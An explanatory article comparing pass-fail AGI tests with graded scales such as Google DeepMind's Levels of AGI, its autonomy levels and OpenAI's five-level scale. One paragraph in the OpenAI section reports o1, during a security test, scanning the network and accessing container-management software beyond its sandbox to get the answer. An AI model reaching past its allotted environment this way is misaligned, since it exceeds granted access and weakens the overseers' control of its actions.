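# Graded and Psychometric Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence

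## Pass-fail tests of AGI and why scales were proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Computer scientists use the term to distinguish broadly capable machines from programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. For a long time people discussed AGI as something a machine either has or lacks, and they proposed tests that a machine would either pass or fail. Since 2023 several groups, including the AI developers Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have proposed graded scales, which place a system at one of several levels or give it a number. Some of these scales borrow from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities with tests.

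### History of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on military technology. Gubrud used it for AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that calls for human intelligence. In his view, they had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

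The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and had doubts about its working title, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which became the book's title when it came out in 2005. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, date the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He liked that the name echoed the "g factor", psychologists' term for general intelligence, but he thought "general" was a weak point because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

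Legg and Goertzel had in mind a machine that could do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to some researchers because they felt projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal. She adds that physical tasks dropped out of the common definitions once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

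OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as The Next Web reported in April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. This definition is closer to Gubrud's, which was based on replacing human labour, than to Legg and Goertzel's, which was based on cognitive tasks.

### Three tests with one verdict

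The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known pass-fail test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online participants from Prolific. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. One of the machines was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses internet slang, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of its games, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Without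 the persona, they judged it to be the human in 36%.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a critic of claims about AI, drew up a different test in 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered Musk a bet of $100,000 that AI would still be unable, in 2029, to do most of the following:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on in it;
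- read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, characters and motives;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talks with a non-expert;
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that allows symbolic verification.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three. A week later he had not replied.

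OpenAI's definition is also a pass-fail test, since a system either outperforms people at most valuable work or does not. But the charter does not list that work or give a rule for counting it.

### Where a single verdict misleads

A machine can pass such a test without general ability. Jones and Bergen sorted the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts and found that the most common concerned writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's share of votes by changing its manner, while the underlying model stayed the same. Some interrogators took a gap in a partner's knowledge as a sign that the partner was human, and these verdicts tended to be right, so a capable model does better if it hides part of what it knows. *Identity from the Outside* (2026),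 a paper on AI imitations of individual people, treats such results as evidence of a "generic" human-likeness in text conversations of a few minutes, judged by strangers.

Marcus's list had a similar gap until June 2024, when he clarified that a single system must complete the three tasks, because three specialist programs "would obviously not count as general". Morris and colleagues write that failing some of the tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but that it is unclear whether completing them shows that it is.

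Failing a pass-fail test doesn't show how close a system came to passing. Under Marcus's terms, Musk loses whether AI manages two of the five tasks or none. The Turing test can hide larger differences. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model, which was given no persona. Both failed, ELIZA with 23% of the votes and GPT-4o with 21%. These results alone make the two look about equal, although GPT-4o can write working code and ELIZA mostly turns a user's phrases back into questions.

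OpenAI has worded the threshold for AGI in several ways. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, two of the company's founders, has "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". A system that does good work under close human direction might satisfy the first phrase but not the second. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. The word "most" in the charter is also ambiguous. If a system outperforms people in 60 of an economy's 100 occupations, and those 60 pay 40% of all wages, it is AGI by number of occupations but not by share of wages. Morris and colleagues also note that a system may be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, and the charter leaves open whether ability alone is enough.

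Even Turing's rule does not draw a sharp line between passing and failing. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its share of votes was not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 without its persona passed among the Prolific participants, with 42%, and failed among the undergraduates, with 28%. It passed on Prolific partly because the 76 games it played there were too few to distinguish 42% from 50%. A larger sample might have turned that pass into a failure.

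As a result, well-informed people reach opposite verdicts on the same systems. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, they do not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual human has either. Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) with flexibility in the real world. The disagreement continued after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two weeks later, Musser (2026) wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years ago, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

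By 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given up on a precise date for AGI. Scientific American reported that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". One of the principles Morris and colleagues proposed is that a definition should describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint.

### Earlier attempts at measurement

Some researchers had wanted a way to measure machine intelligence long before. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "psychometric AI", which aimed to build machines that perform well on all established and validated tests of human mental ability.

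In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure adds up the agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because the weights depend on a measure of complexity that no program can compute in general. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe published an "anytime" test intended as a usable version. It places an agent in interactive environments that a program generates and, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), accommodates agents of different levels and speeds of intelligence. The society, a group of researchers in the field, also writes that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

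### The levels of driving automation

The newer scales were modeled on the car industry's standard levels of driving automation. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the first of these scales in "Levels of AGI", wrote that they hoped to do for AGI what those levels had done for discussion of autonomous vehicles.

SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) summarises the original J3016 standard, which the engineering body issued in January 2014. Its levels run from 0, no driving automation, to 5, full driving automation. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it does all the driving under set conditions, but the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a driver to take over within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

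SAE describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative", so a higher number does not mean a better car. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" can steer on nearly all roads but is Level 2 because the driver has to supervise it. A driverless taxi that serves only a few districts of one city is Level 4. Seven years after the first edition, SAE's 2021 revision still had to correct and clarify concepts that readers had frequently misread.

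Driving is a single task, and the SAE levels depend on who does which part of it. A scale for AGI has to cover many tasks and compare a machine's results with people's, so its designers need ideas from the measurement of human abilities.

### Measurement terms

A percentile is the share of a reference group that a given performance equals or beats, so it means little unless the group is specified. Suppose 50 of 1,000 adults can read French, and a program translates French better than 10 of those 50 and worse than the other 40. The program is at the 20th percentile among the French readers but at the 96th among all 1,000 adults, because it also beats the 950 who know no French. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which makes their levels harder to reach than if they compared it with the whole population.

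The driving levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks things in order without fixing the size of the steps between them. The move from Level 2 to Level 3 hands the entire driving task to the machine, while the move from Level 0 to Level 1 may add only adaptive cruise control. Averages on such a scale have no clear meaning, so a car that reaches Level 1 in town and Level 3 on motorways is not a Level 2 car. Percentage scores can be added and averaged, but they depend on which questions the test contains. A pupil who answers all ten easy questions and none of the ten hard ones scores 50%. If the examiner replaces five of the easy questions with hard ones, the same pupil scores 25% with no change in knowledge.

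Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains correlations among many tests by a few underlying abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the simplest explanation is that one ability, called the general factor or *g*, contributes to all of them. Suppose vocabulary depends on *g* with a strength of 0.8, arithmetic with 0.7 and picture puzzles with 0.6. The correlation between any two tests should then be the product of their strengths, which gives 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 for vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.42 for arithmetic and puzzles. Researchers compare these predictions with real scores. If a new reading test correlates with vocabulary much more strongly than *g* predicts, they add a narrower factor, perhaps for language. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis of a 2025 percentage score for AGI, grew out of this kind of work.

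Not everyone accepts the general factor as a real property of minds. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist interviewed by Scientific American, regards IQ tests as snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Factor analysis also describes how members of one population differ from each other, so a pattern found among people need not hold among machines; a pocket calculator, for example, excels at arithmetic but has no vocabulary.

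Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. An arithmetic test with long written problems is partly a reading test, so a weak reader who is good at arithmetic will do badly on it. Mitchell has the same worry about giving machines the bar exam. A person's high score suggests that the person can do many other things that lawyers do, but a machine's score does not support the same inference because its training data may have included similar questions.

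Measurement invariance means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups. If it holds, two test-takers of equal ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. It fails, for example, when a mathematics test uses long written problems in the native speakers' language, because recent immigrants of equal mathematical skill will tend to score lower. It can also fail between people and machines. Psychologists test short-term memory by reading out a string of digits for the listener to repeat, and most adults manage about seven. A language model that repeats 50 has the whole string in its input while it answers, so a percentile that ranks it among human listeners does not compare the same ability.

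## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The first of the new scales came from eight researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI two decades earlier. Morris and colleagues posted their paper in November 2023. A revised version, *Position* (2024), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, and a fifth version followed in September 2025. The scale grades performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

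### The six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions of AGI, including the Turing test, OpenAI's charter and Marcus's five tasks. They drew six requirements for any definition from the strengths and faults of these nine.

1. Focus on capabilities, not processes. A definition should describe what a system can do, not how it works inside. AGI therefore doesn't have to think as people do, be conscious or have feelings. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a computer that literally has a mind, is impractical as a definition because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness.
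2. Focus on generality and performance. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models such as GPT-4 were already AGI, since they could handle many topics, languages and kinds of task. Morris and her co-authors replied that breadth is not enough if a model can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong.
3. Focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Physical skills make a system more general, but AGI doesn't need them. It does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.
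4. Focus on potential, not deployment. A system counts as AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if law or custom keeps it out of use.
5. Focus on ecological validity, meaning that test tasks should resemble things people do and value in real life. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. The paper's authors liked the complex, realistic task but thought that a test of profit alone was too narrow and might encourage harmful behaviour.
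6. Focus on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Each level should have its own benchmarks, its own known risks and its own ways for people to work with the system.

### The matrix of levels

The scale has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. Narrow systems do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The table gives the requirement for each level and some of the example systems, whose placements are approximate and date from 2023.

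| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson | not yet achieved |
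| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

Amazon Mechanical Turk is general but not AI, because it is an online marketplace where people do small tasks. SHRDLU, from the early 1970s, followed typed instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is Superhuman because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. A general system at Level 5 might also do things that no person can do. The paper's examples include decoding thoughts from brain signals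 and communicating with animals.

Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with an unskilled human, while Level 2 and above compare it only with skilled adults. The matrix has no separate level for performance between an unskilled human's and the median skilled adult's, so a model can improve a great deal without changing its level. For example, a system at the 45th percentile of skilled translators is Emerging at translation, and so is one that translates only slightly better than a person with a phrasebook.

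Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depend on factual accuracy. They therefore classified the models as Emerging AGI overall. They suggested that developers publish each model's mix of levels in its model card, the document that describes the model for its users.

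They also placed older definitions on the scale. They thought Competent AGI matched many earlier ideas of AGI and might bring rapid social change. The definitions of Legg, Suleyman and the roboticist Murray Shanahan fit this level best. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI, and OpenAI's threshold of replacing human labour is closer to Virtuoso AGI. So two people who ask whether a system "is AGI" may have different levels in mind. The 2023 paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, three levels below the one closest to OpenAI's definition.

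### What counts as "most" tasks

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. It may perform above that level on some tasks and below it on others. The rule doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most".

Suppose testers agree on 20 cognitive tasks. A system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 12 of them and does somewhat better than an unskilled person on the other eight. The system is Competent AGI if "most" tasks means more than half, but only Emerging AGI if "most" means 90%, which would require reaching that percentile on 18.

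Both readings have some support in the paper. In the main text, a system that passes "the majority" of a benchmark at some level can be assumed to have reached that level. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues decline to set a figure but expect it to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since individual people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent. They give 90% as an example. Elsewhere they write that testers can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding "several" tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately.

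These rules conflict for the invented system. It passes a majority of the tasks at Competent level, so it should get the grade, but it also fails eight, which is surely "several". The rules are consistent only if "the majority" means nearly all the tasks. The paper also does not specify whether some tasks are compulsory. If learning a new skill were compulsory, a system that passed the other 19 tasks but failed that one would stay at Emerging.

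The grade also depends on who counts as skilled. Suppose one of the 20 tasks is drafting a contract. Of 1,000 adults who have drafted one, 200 are lawyers. The system's contracts are at least as good as those of 600 of the 800 non-lawyers and 60 of the 200 lawyers. The system is at the 66th percentile of everyone who has drafted a contract, but at the 30th percentile of the lawyers.

For many tasks, testers could define the reference group as either professionals or anyone with experience. Suppose the result of 12 came from using professionals for some tasks and anyone with experience for others. The system would lose three of its passes if the testers used professionals throughout, and gain six if they used anyone with experience throughout.

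| Who counts as skilled | Tasks at Competent level | Grade if "most" means more than half | Grade if "most" means at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mixture of both groups | 12 of 20 | Competent | Emerging |
| professionals only | 9 of 20 | Emerging | Emerging |
| anyone with experience | 18 of 20 | Competent | Competent |

The system's answers are the same in every row.

*Levels of AGI* is loose about the reference group in at least one case. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model makes better images than most people can draw, but Expert level requires a comparison with people who are skilled at drawing, and most people are not. DALL-E 2 might have received a lower grade if compared with professional illustrators.

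"Levels of AGI" also said that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write prompts that brought out its best work, and skilled prompt writers were selling their prompts online. The paper therefore concluded that benchmarks should measure the performance people actually get, which is hard to reconcile with its principle that potential is enough. The principle may only mean that a system need not be on the market to qualify. If so, testers could still have ordinary users operate it.

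A percentile also depends on which tools the human group may use. A safety test for self-driving cars should probably compare them with drivers who have some modern driver assistance, because most of the drivers they would replace have it. According to the paper, whether people may use AI tools in other comparisons depends on the task.

### The missing benchmark

Grading a system reliably requires a standard set of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not supply. They considered the work too complex for a single paper and wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part. They did say that a benchmark should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the ability to learn new skills. Some tasks would be open-ended or interactive, although people might have to judge the results. Standard human intelligence tests could be included only after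 researchers had checked that they suit machines.

They also leaned towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry, because most of these have legitimate uses too. Testers could isolate such tasks from the outside world. But a public test might help malicious developers train for these abilities, and the paper offers no solution.

The benchmark would have to be "living", with a procedure for inventing new tasks and agreeing on them, because nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do. A system would need to pass a majority of the tasks, including the new ones. Testers might always find another failure, but at some point the remaining failures would be too specialised to matter.

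Adding tasks to a living benchmark can also change a system's grade when the system itself hasn't changed. If testers add ten tasks and the invented system reaches Competent level on two of them, its total goes from 12 of 20 to 14 of 30, or 47%. That is below half, so its grade falls back to Emerging AGI. Whoever chooses the new tasks can therefore strongly influence the grade, and grades given to two systems in different years are comparable only if testers run the same version of the benchmark on both.

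More than two years later, in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026) wrote for Google DeepMind in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence were still lacking. They announced a new research programme, listed ten cognitive abilities that a test should cover, and launched a public contest to build such tools.

### Levels of autonomy

A system's capabilities don't determine how people use it, so Morris and colleagues proposed a separate scale of autonomy, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work. The scale runs from 0 to 5, like the levels of driving automation.

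| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that makes it likely | Risks it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none | existing risks only |
| 1: Tool | the person controls the task and automates routine parts | checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | the AI does substantive work, but only when a person calls on it | summarising a set of documents | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
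| 3: Collaborator | the person and the AI work as equals | training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | emotional attachment to machines, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads, with human guidance or help | predicting protein structures | Expert AGI | mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | the AI works on its own | an autonomous personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI, ASI | misalignment, concentration of power |

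Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The 2023 paper described autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked".

A narrow system generally needs a higher level of performance than a general one to play the same role. The Consultant role, for example, becomes likely with an Expert narrow system or an Emerging general one. This is because general systems perform unevenly, so one that is Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at the task for which somebody consults it.

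Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible, but people can still choose less of it. A teacher may want pupils to write an essay without AI, and a learner driver needs a car that does not drive itself. A hospital could use a very capable model only to answer doctors' questions, which would make it a Consultant, and the main risk would be that doctors trust it too much. If the same model ran treatment by itself, it would bring the risks of an Agent (Autonomy Level 5). Besides being skilled, a system at that level is supposed to act as people intend without constant supervision and to know when to consult them.

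Some risks depend more on capability than on autonomy. Below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expected most of the danger to come from careless or malicious human actions. At Expert AGI, job losses become a larger concern, while the risk of the system doing a task badly falls. They linked the most extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, to Virtuoso AGI and ASI. The order in which a system acquires its skills also affects risk. A system that learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it learns to reason about ethics may be dangerous, and its overall level would not reflect this.

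*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which proposes its own measure of self-directed behaviour, objects that the framework's autonomy levels describe choices people make about deployment and not a system's intrinsic capacity for self-direction. That is true, but Morris and her co-authors did this deliberately. They wanted to describe styles of partnership, whereas older scales of automation focus on how much control a designer gives up to the computer. The levels therefore don't show whether a model would set goals for itself if nobody gave it any. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, describes the framework as a progression of capability "along an autonomy axis", which merges the autonomy levels with the separate levels of capability.

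### Exceptional AGI in safety planning

The scale's most important use so far has been in Google DeepMind's safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company intends to prevent AI from causing harm severe enough to threaten humanity. Two of its authors, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, also worked on the Levels of AGI. The plan takes Level 4 as its working level of capability and renames it from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which its authors thought described the level better. The fifth version of the Levels paper records the change in a footnote.

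The plan by Shah and colleagues covers systems up to Level 4, including ones that act on their own and take part in improving AI, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work. They call the choice of Level 4 illustrative, because different harms depend on different capabilities and will not all appear at one level. Google DeepMind's safeguards can apply before a model reaches Level 4. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, testers look for particular dangerous capabilities, and a high enough score on one of those tests calls for protective measures.

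The plan also uses the level for forecasts. It defines a "short timeline" as one in which Exceptional AGI arrives before the end of the decade, and describes powerful AI by 2030 as plausible. Naming a level makes such a forecast clearer because, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions. But some ambiguity remains. In the plan, an Exceptional AGI matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on "a wide range" of non-physical tasks, while the Levels paper requires most tasks. A system that reached this standard on a third of all cognitive tasks by 2030 might meet the plan's definition but not the Levels paper's.

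Shah and colleagues compared some systems with people, and their figures show how much a grade still depends on judgement. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 reached the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming problems from the website Codeforces. Compared with the website's users, that is Competent performance, one percentile point short of Expert. But many of those users practise for contests, so o1 might rank higher among all working programmers. The model also scored above people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. Shah and colleagues did not assign o1 a level, and their plan describes the general systems of the time as mostly well below human experts on many tasks.

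They also reported that in 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between players' ratings. The highest rating any person had reached was 2882, so the program would be expected to win about 98.8% of the points against that player. This is a clear case of Superhuman Narrow AI. Level 5 is the highest level, so a program that beats every human stays there however much stronger it becomes.

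The September 2025 version of the Levels paper still places only systems from 2023 on its scale. Outsiders have rated later models, including the research firm Forrester, which judged GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Meta-ethics and AI*, a philosophy paper from the same month, still describes language models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek as "emerging or rudimentary" AGI. The paper did not test any models, so its label is weak evidence about current systems.

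Papers that borrow the scale often change it. *Meta-ethics and AI* combines Levels 2 to 4 into a single "competent AGI", which outperforms 50–99% of skilled adults. This puts a system of average skill in the same group as one in the top 1%. The paper also treats moral reasoning as an essential part of any AGI benchmark, which Morris and her co-authors did not explicitly require. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a survey inspired by the Levels, has only three levels. Its Level 2, "Superhuman AGI", means that AI can fully replace people in real-world tasks. A reader who sees "Level 2" or "Superhuman" without its source can't tell which standard applies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, keeps the original percentiles but uses the new name "Exceptional".

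### Criticisms and replies

The most direct criticism concerns the split into narrow and general columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, called the Levels a valuable starting point but argued that generality comes in degrees. Their own scale has six steps. A G.0 system has no ability at all, and a G.1 system has a single speciality, such as one game. A G.2 system masters a group of closely related tasks, and a G.3 system works across several different domains. A G.4 system covers most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system covers all of them.

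On this scale AlphaGo is G.1 and a self-driving Waymo taxi is G.2, whereas the matrix would put both in the narrow column. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both G.3. The finer steps are therefore more useful for telling specialised systems apart than for telling apart the language models that people argue about. The scale also doesn't define how well an agent must do a task to "master" it, and G.4 again requires a "majority", this time of domains.

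The text of the Levels paper treats generality as a matter of degree, although its table sorts systems into two columns, Narrow and General. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and they write that physical abilities would increase it. But they never say how wide the range must be for a system to count as General rather than Narrow.

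*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists rival definitions, including one from José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that avoids the word "most". They call an agent fully general only if it can do all tasks up to the same level of difficulty, measured by the resources the tasks require. A weak system that can do every easy task is therefore fully general, but one that proves difficult theorems and fails at some easy puzzles is not, even if it does well enough on most tasks to count as Competent AGI on the Google DeepMind scale. This definition tests evenness more strictly, but it requires measuring the difficulty of very different tasks on one scale.

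Some psychologists doubt that there is a general ability to grade. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". In her view, different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. Her objection does not undermine the grades themselves, because the Levels define generality as a count of tasks and don't assume a single underlying ability. But it suggests that strength in one area may come at the expense of another, which would make it harder for any system to reach a high level on nearly all tasks.

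In the same article, Morris defended the decision to grade systems by results. She acknowledged "important scientific questions" about how language models produce their answers, but said that she and her co-authors wanted to recognize the practical side of what was happening. She said people appreciated a "very practical, empirical definition". The magazine pointed out that the paper did not specify the tasks, the number of tasks that separates a narrow system from a general one, or a way to measure human skill for comparison. Morris replied that finding the right tasks remained "an active area of research".

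In later work, Google DeepMind partly accepts this criticism. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell et al., 2026) describes the Levels as a first step that treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. It then proposes a list of cognitive abilities to test and a procedure for comparing AI systems with people on each one.

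## OpenAI's five-level scale

OpenAI drew up its own scale eight months after the Google DeepMind paper appeared. Morris and colleagues had graded systems in that paper by comparing their results with people's, whereas OpenAI's levels describe what a system does, from conversing to solving problems, taking actions, innovating and doing the work of an organisation. The company doesn't seem to have published the scale in full, so most of what outsiders know comes from one news report and later remarks by Sam Altman.

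### The July 2024 report

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) reported on 11 July that OpenAI had shared its five levels with employees at an all-hands meeting that Tuesday, according to a company spokesperson. Executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together, according to the full text, which the South African site TechCentral republished.

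Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document with a short phrase for each level and also described the levels in its own words. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the phrases from the document.

| Level | Name | Phrase in OpenAI's document | Description in Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | can converse with people in ordinary language |
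| 2 | Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | systems that can take actions | can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | can do the work of an organisation |

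The two versions of Level 3 differ greatly. A program that books a restaurant table meets the version that requires taking actions, but not the one that requires working for several days. The versions of Level 4 also differ. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, arguably aids in invention because biologists use its predictions, but "come up with" suggests that the new idea has to be the system's own.

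Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. They also demonstrated a research project based on GPT-4, and an unnamed person told Bloomberg that OpenAI thought it showed some new skills close to human reasoning. The Decoder noted a somewhat different forecast from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who expected PhD-level AI in about a year and a half.

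According to Bloomberg, OpenAI considered the levels a work in progress. It planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and its board, and to share the levels outside the company, and it might adjust them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a fuller version. The reported wording lists no tasks and gives no rule for deciding when a system has moved up a level.

### Where OpenAI's leaders placed their models

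Two months later, at a T-Mobile event in September, Altman placed o1 on the scale. The model works through a problem at length before it answers, and he said its reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first stage to the beginning of the second, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He compared o1 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and expected improvements as large as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He also said that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly", a forecast that gave McKay (2024) the headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*.

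Altman had only just placed o1 at the start of Level 2, and there was some evidence for this. Shah and colleagues reported that it scored above people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. But o1 had also done something that fits the short phrase for Level 3, "systems that can take actions." In a security test, OpenAI told it to exploit a flaw in a program running in a container, a sealed-off software environment. When the container stopped running, o1 scanned the network, gained access to the software that managed the containers, and found the information there. Nobody had spelled out these actions for it, so o1 would already have been an agent if that phrase were the whole definition.

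In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that some people would call each of the five levels AGI. As PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* (2025) reports, he hoped the levels would give "some more specific grounding on where we are" than asking whether a system is AGI. In a blog post that month he wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025, which would be a step to Level 3.

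By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were mostly describing progress in terms other than the five levels. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* covered a note by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about a "third phase" for OpenAI. The company's research targets that year were an "automated research intern" and then an automated AI researcher by March 2028, neither of which is a level on the scale. OpenAI may still use the scale internally, but it no longer seems to announce new models by level.

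### Level 3 and measured task lengths

Level 3 is the easiest level to compare with data because "several days" is the only quantity in the scale's reported wording. The nearest measurement comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

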